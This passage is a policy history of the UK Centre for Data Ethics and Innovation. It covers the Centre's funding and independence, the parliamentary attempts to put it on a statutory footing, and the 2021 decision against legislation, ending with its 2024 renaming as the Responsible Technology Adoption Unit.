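Taylor told the committee that the Centre had £2.5 million of its original £9 million for the next twelve months. He said this was not enough to make much difference to public awareness, or to find out exactly where organisations were using algorithms across the whole economy. Nor could the Centre send what he called a "hit team" to every regulator with an AI problem, at least in its first year. He was personally interested in whether the NHS should get a financial return when companies profit from its data, but he had no budget for that either.

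Ashton had told peers he expected the £9 million to be sufficient. Taylor thought the Centre would need to be larger to cover the range of issues the public would reasonably expect, even without new powers, though he declined to name a sum. Money was probably not the main constraint at first. In January staff expected to underspend by about £100,000 in the year to March, no doubt partly because the Centre was still hiring. But by March 2019, when the board reviewed the next year's budget, a significant extra request from government would have meant asking for more money or postponing other work, according to CDEI's minutes. Even then, someone at the meeting suggested that a shortage of technical skills was a greater risk than the budget.

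The Centre's money also came through DCMS, which gave the department another way to influence it. Taylor said the £2.5 million did not depend on particular projects, although the Centre had agreed to carry out certain work. He wanted the board to have a core sum to spend on subjects it chose, and said members would be nervous if future funding were tied too closely to named projects. He told MPs that until there was legislation, the Centre's independence rested on how board members behaved and whether they were willing to agree to a programme. That arrangement was fragile because the minister also appointed the members, for only two years at a time.

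The March strategy settled several points that the terms of reference had left open. The Centre would apply generally accepted ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy and accountability, rather than write its own, and would point out where society had not yet agreed on any. It would advise the AI Council and the Office for AI on the ethics of their work, as it was already doing for the Office's trials of data trusts. It would make formal agreements with other bodies where they seemed useful, so its boundaries with regulators still depended largely on goodwill. The Centre would judge itself by whether government, industry and regulators adopted its advice and changed their behaviour, and it promised to publish its first assessment in spring 2020.

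In January, the board had asked for stronger language about independence from government. In one sentence of the published strategy, the Centre described itself as "not a separate legal entity" and as working independently of the government.

### The first in the world?

In the foreword to the November response, Wright called the Centre the first body of its kind in the world. The press release that day described it more narrowly as "the world's first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation".

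Germany's Data Ethics Commission is the strongest counterexample to the Treasury's claim that the Centre was a world first. The German federal government gave this panel of experts a year to propose rules for data and AI. It began work in September 2018, two months before the Centre opened, and reported in October 2019. The commission did not yet exist when the Treasury first made its claim in November 2017, so Britain can fairly say it announced such a body first. By the time of the launch, the Centre was a first only as a government adviser on both ethics and innovation with its own staff and no fixed end date.

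The MP Damien Moore asked Taylor to compare the Centre with two research institutes, Canada's Vector Institute and Germany's DFKI. Taylor replied that the German example was "much more of an advisory committee", while the Centre had an established staff and aimed to find solutions as well as point out problems. His description does not suit DFKI and fits Germany's Data Ethics Commission much better, so he may have had the commission in mind, though he did not name it. The contrast was awkward because the Centre was itself an advisory committee in form, and its staff belonged to DCMS.

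Taylor thought the Canadian model was probably closer to the British one but admitted he knew less about it. France, he said, was considering much the same issues inside a ministry, "without the independence". He also praised Canada's framework for government use of AI systems and said that Singapore's financial regulator had done some of the most advanced thinking in its field. He told MPs that every country was "coming up with something" and that he thought Britain had quite a good answer, which it still needed to test.

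Ministers wanted the Centre to help Britain lead the global debate, but the Centre wrote in its strategy that it would first have to build the profile and expertise to make such leadership credible. For its first two years it planned mainly to follow developments abroad and take part in existing forums.

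## The dispute over a basis in law

The Centre opened without a statutory footing, although ministers had promised one. Opposition politicians had been asking for a data ethics body with a basis in law since November 2017, before the Centre had a name, and most people who answered the question in the 2018 consultation agreed. The main disagreement was over timing. Speakers also confused the argument by using "statutory" to describe several quite different kinds of body.

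### Three kinds of body

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which exists under an Act of Parliament, licenses fertility clinics and research on embryos. A data ethics body on that model could have stopped a company from using an algorithm. The Committee on Climate Change also exists under an Act, but it only recommends limits on emissions, and ministers decide whether to adopt them. The Centre was an advisory committee without a basis in an Act.

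| | Regulator created by statute | Adviser created by statute | Advisory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | HFEA | Committee on Climate Change | The Centre from 2018 |
| Permanence | Ministers normally need Parliament's consent to abolish it | Same | A minister can close it or change its task |
| Independence | An Act can limit ministers' say over its decisions | An Act can fix its duties and who receives its reports | Rests on ministers' restraint and members' behaviour |
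| Powers | Makes or enforces rules, for example through licences | Cannot enforce rules, but an Act may let it demand information | Gives advice only |

An Act guarantees less than the table may suggest. Unless the Act provides otherwise, ministers can still choose the members and the Treasury can still cut the budget. Unless Parliament grants it more, a statutory adviser also has no more power over companies than an advisory committee has.

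Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, who led for Labour on the subject in the Lords, did not always distinguish between regulatory and advisory models. Hansard's *Data Protection Bill [HL] Debate* (2017) records him suggesting that the new body might borrow from both the HFEA, a regulator, and the Committee on Climate Change, an advisory body. A year later he told the DCMS minister, Lord Ashton, that the model had been the HFEA, and spoke of a body that "could regulate", although the board he had proposed in 2017 would not have been a regulator.

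### Amendments to the Data Protection Bill

Parliament was then considering the Data Protection Bill, which updated British law to fit the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). On 13 November 2017, nine days before the Budget, Stevenson moved Amendment 78A. The amendment, recorded in Hansard's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017), would have required the Secretary of State to appoint an independent Personal Data Ethics Advisory Board as soon as practicable after the Bill became law.

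The board would have monitored technical advances, protected people's rights over their data, and made sure that any trade-off between those rights and the uses of data was made openly. It would also have collected good practice and improved people's skills in managing data. Each year it would have reported to the Secretary of State, who would have had to lay the report before Parliament. Under the amendment, the board would have been a statutory adviser with no enforcement powers and no right to information.

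Stevenson's main argument was that people who did not trust the new system would not take part in it. Lord Clement-Jones supported him and thought the body should set principles but perhaps not regulate.

According to Hansard, Ashton replied that the amendment was too narrow because it covered only personal data. Companies and public bodies can exploit large anonymous datasets in ways that raise ethical questions, but such datasets are not legally personal data. He also feared that the board would clash with the Information Commissioner, whom the Bill made the country's sole supervisory authority for data protection. One of her functions was to "keep abreast of evolving technology", which was very close to the board's task of monitoring technical advances.

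These objections to the drafting were reasonable, but they did not justify leaving the new body without a basis in law. Ministers could have widened the clause, perhaps in another bill, and stated that the Commissioner's functions took precedence. When a peer asked whether this Bill would establish the government's own data ethics body, Ashton answered that the body's remit would be far broader than the Bill. Stevenson replied, "That is a no, then," and withdrew the amendment.

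A week later he proposed a code of ethics instead. The Commissioner would have had six months after the Act passed to prepare it, and could have fined organisations that did not comply, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Lords propose a data ethics code of practice*. The code would have included a duty of care towards the people whose data an organisation held, and guidance on matters such as default privacy settings. Lord Puttnam compared it to the Highway Code of 1931, which taught road users their duties to one another. Clement-Jones said that a code and an ethics body belonged together.

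Ashton opposed the code largely because it came closer to regulation than the board had. He said the Commissioner applied the law and was "not a moral philosopher". If she had to judge whether a use of data reduced inequality or benefited the public, he argued, she would become a regulator on a much larger scale, just when her office had to introduce the new law and prepare for Brexit. He added that the Bill already allowed the Secretary of State to require new codes, though he did not expect ministers to use the power soon.

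Ashton also said the government was considering the HFEA and the Committee on Climate Change as examples, but that its own data ethics body was "more likely to be an advisory body". The government announced an advisory body in the Budget two days later, and Stevenson's code never became law. In 2018 Stevenson told peers that the Centre "came out of" his amendments, which overstates their role, since the Conservatives had promised a commission six months before he moved the first one.

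### New clause 17

The Labour MP Darren Jones made another attempt in a Commons committee on 22 March 2018, while the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the use of Facebook data was in the news. His new clause 17, printed in Hansard's *Data Protection Bill [Lords] (Eighth sitting) Debate* (2018), reused most of the Lords amendment, including the board and its annual report. Jones softened one of the board's functions from protecting people's rights to monitoring their protection, but kept the line about technical advances that Ashton had criticised.

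The clause also brought back the ethics code, which the board would work with the Commissioner to prepare. She would set the fine for any organisation that did not follow it. Within a year of the Act, ministers would have had to lay draft regulations on the board's functions before both Houses for approval.

Jones said the clause sought "merely to understand, educate and inform". That description is hard to reconcile with a code backed by fines, even if only the Commissioner would have imposed them. The board would have been an adviser that also helped to write binding rules, a role somewhere between those of the HFEA and the Committee on Climate Change.

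He welcomed the Centre but worried about its future. An advisory group inside a department could lose its place on "a future Minister's whim", or the Treasury could stop funding it. He thought a basis in law would give it influence across departments, including under ministers less willing to listen. He also feared that the Centre would drift away from ethics. The Budget's words about AI adoption had encouraged that fear, as had job advertisements in January 2018 that linked the Centre to plans to make the UK the best place in the world for AI businesses. He thought a legal duty to monitor and explain ethical questions would serve as an "anchor".

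Jones also relied on the Commissioner's statement to a select committee that the country needed a public debate about right and wrong in technology, but that it was not her job to hold it. Ashton had used a similar point to reject the ethics code, whereas Jones took it to mean that some other body needed the duty.

New clause 17 would have given the board less security than Jones wanted. It set no budget, so the Treasury could still have underfunded the board, and it gave the board no right to demand information from a department or a company. Jones accepted that a later Parliament could repeal the clause. But a minister who wanted to abolish the board or drop its annual report would have had to ask Parliament first and defend the decision in debate.

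Margot James, speaking for the government, agreed that a public debate was needed and said the Centre would address much of Jones's concern. Daniel Zeichner, another Labour MP, also wanted a statutory basis, and complained that Parliament was almost asking the Commissioner to "save the world". But Jones withdrew the clause in return for what he called the minister's "warm words of co-operation". He planned to launch a cross-party commission on technology ethics and hoped to influence the Centre through it. The following February, he told Taylor that he had tried to put the Centre on a statutory footing and "failed miserably".

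### The case for waiting

The Data Protection Act became law in May 2018. About three weeks later, DCMS opened its consultation on the Centre and promised to seek a statutory footing for it "as soon as possible". DCMS called this footing critical to the Centre's long-term capacity, independence and authority. It had in mind an adviser created by statute, possibly an arm's length body (a public body that works at some distance from ministers). An arm's length body would need separate approval within government.

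DCMS also thought the Centre might eventually need a power to request information from businesses, regulators, public bodies and government departments. A significant new power would require further legislation and probably another consultation. The department wanted to start work quickly and use the first phase to find out which functions the Centre should have.

DCMS reported strong support among respondents for putting the Centre on a statutory footing, though a smaller number worried that this might confuse the regulatory landscape. Many agreed that legislation should come only after the Centre had reviewed its functions and programme. There was less agreement about its powers, although some respondents suggested a right to request information. The final terms of reference therefore required the Centre to work out what powers it might need.

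In June the government promised to act "as soon as possible". By November it had made the promise more conditional, saying it would act at the "earliest appropriate opportunity", after the initial phase and subject to approvals and "legislative space". None of these conditions was unusual, but together they gave a later minister several ways to delay without formally breaking the promise.

When James presented the Centre to the Commons on behalf of DCMS on 20 November, Liam Byrne objected that it lacked "any statutory basis for either its independence or its focus". James replied that it would become independent, and that ministers would legislate as soon as parliamentary time allowed. She believed the Centre had to be totally independent of government to become the world-leading authority she wanted. Her answer implied that the independence her department had promised for the trial period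 was less than total.

In the Lords the next day, Stevenson saw a problem with the trial period, because the government would probably judge whether the Centre had succeeded, even though the Centre was meant to look at big issues "without fear or favour". He also asked whether an advisory committee could get information from the large international technology companies. Ashton, again answering for DCMS, said that as far as he knew it had no specific power to do so, and that the government could consider one when it legislated.

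Ashton thought the HFEA was a poor guide because Parliament had been able to debate much of embryology before the science was in use. AI was already in use, so the government was dealing with "a moving target" and wanted to start. Ministers would first see how the Centre worked and how it fitted alongside existing bodies.

The best argument for delaying legislation was that the Centre's functions could be tested first. Nobody yet knew whether the Centre would be useful, and an Act based on guesses could have fixed the wrong duties in law. The speed of technical change was a weaker argument, because it applied mainly to detailed rules. Parliament could have passed a short Act that created an advisory body and let it choose its subjects, and Jones's clause had left the detail to regulations. Legislative time was short, but ministers had just had a data bill before Parliament for months. They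 might have had trouble fitting so broad a body into that bill, as Stevenson later admitted of his own amendments.

### What Taylor thought statute would change

In February 2019, Vicky Ford, a Conservative member of the Science and Technology Committee, asked Taylor what difference a statutory footing would make. He said he did not think it would make "the blindest bit of difference", because the board understood its duty and would act independently anyway, and its only power was to advise. When Ford suggested that Britain should set an example to other countries, he agreed that securing an advisory body's independence and terms of reference in law was "absolutely the right thing to do", but he did not expect the lack of a statutory footing to cause problems in practice.

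Taylor admitted to Jones that he could not compel a department to cooperate, which does not quite contradict what he had told Ford. An Act that only declared the Centre independent would not have given it access to other departments' files, but a power to obtain information would have. Taylor said the Centre would naturally ask for such a power first, and perhaps then for a requirement that regulators respond to its recommendations. He thought it wrong to ask for either until the Centre had tested its methods.

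Jones gave an example of why the power might matter. Academics had reviewed the ethics of a police force's system for predicting crime, but they received documents with the important parts blacked out because the suppliers regarded their algorithms as commercially sensitive. The police could still say they had held an ethics review. Taylor agreed that the Centre would probably have to work with regulators that could demand full documents. It was already working informally with the ICO on targeting.

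That was a sensible workaround when a regulator had the right powers and wanted to help. It was less useful for questions outside any regulator's remit, and finding such gaps in regulation was one of the Centre's main tasks.

Jones also thought the Centre should have been in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government. Being in DCMS had caused Taylor no difficulty. He said ministers were waiting until they legislated to decide how to fund the Centre and whether it should eventually report to Parliament instead of the Secretary of State.

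He hoped that would happen early in 2020, but could not promise it. Research Professional News correctly reported that the Centre would have no statutory footing until at least 2020, but added that the aim was to give it "statutory powers". Taylor had spoken of a statutory footing and had explicitly declined to bid for powers yet.

### How the promise ended

No legislation came in early 2020, and by the end of that year ministers were reconsidering the Centre's purpose. In the National Data Strategy, on which they consulted, they planned for it to monitor AI, work in partnership with other organisations and test possible interventions. DCMS's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) repeated these three functions in February and said the government was still considering the matter.

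Peers had asked for a more ambitious Centre that would publish national standards for ethical AI, with one framework for developing it and another for using it, and challenge unethical uses by governments and companies. In its replies on ethics and regulation, DCMS neither accepted nor rejected the proposal for standards, and did not mention a statutory footing for the Centre. A government about to legislate would probably have said so there, although the omission was not yet a decision against legislation.

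John Whittingdale, a minister at DCMS, announced the decision in a written statement on 10 September 2021. After an internal review and the consultation on the data strategy, he gave the Centre the "primary role of operationalising government's data and AI policy". It would concentrate on current government priorities and work with partners to try out ways of using data responsibly. It already had pilots in fields such as transport, recruitment and social care.

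Whittingdale wrote that, given this new work, the Centre's status as an expert committee was adequate, and the government was not planning to put it on a statutory footing "at this time". The Centre would not report to Parliament separately from DCMS, which ended the separate annual report promised in 2018. Parliament would examine the Centre like any other part of the department's work.

His reasoning was consistent, since a body that carries out government policy needs less protection from government than one that criticises it. But his conclusion depended on changing the Centre's job from giving independent advice to carrying out policy. In 2018 ministers had called a statutory footing the most effective way to secure the credibility and accountability of an independent adviser. In his statement, he did not explain why that was wrong, or who would now give independent advice.

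Jones's 2018 warning proved the most accurate. A later minister changed the Centre's purpose and ended its separate reporting without needing a vote in Parliament, and moved it towards putting AI and data to use, much as Jones had feared. Jones also imagined a Treasury cut, but the statement does not mention one, and the Centre survived. Stevenson was also right that the government would judge its own adviser, since Whittingdale relied on an internal review.

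Taylor's prediction was less accurate, though not entirely wrong. The Centre published both of its first reviews, and ministers later credited them with influencing policy, so the lack of an Act does not seem to have stopped it from giving advice. But the board's independence had depended on its members, whom ministers chose. In 2021 ministers appointed a new advisory board to support work "closely aligned with government priorities". Several existing members stayed, and Edwina Dunn became interim chair.

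An Act might not have preserved the Centre's original role. A government with a secure majority could have amended the Act, and a loosely written Act might have allowed the same change of role. But if the Act had set out the Centre's advisory duties and required an annual report, as the amendments of 2017 and 2018 would have done for the board they proposed, ministers would have had to argue for the change in Parliament.

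In February 2024 the government renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. By then it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had taken over digital policy from DCMS a year earlier. The new name omitted "ethics" and "innovation" and included "adoption", the word in the 2017 Budget that had worried Jones.
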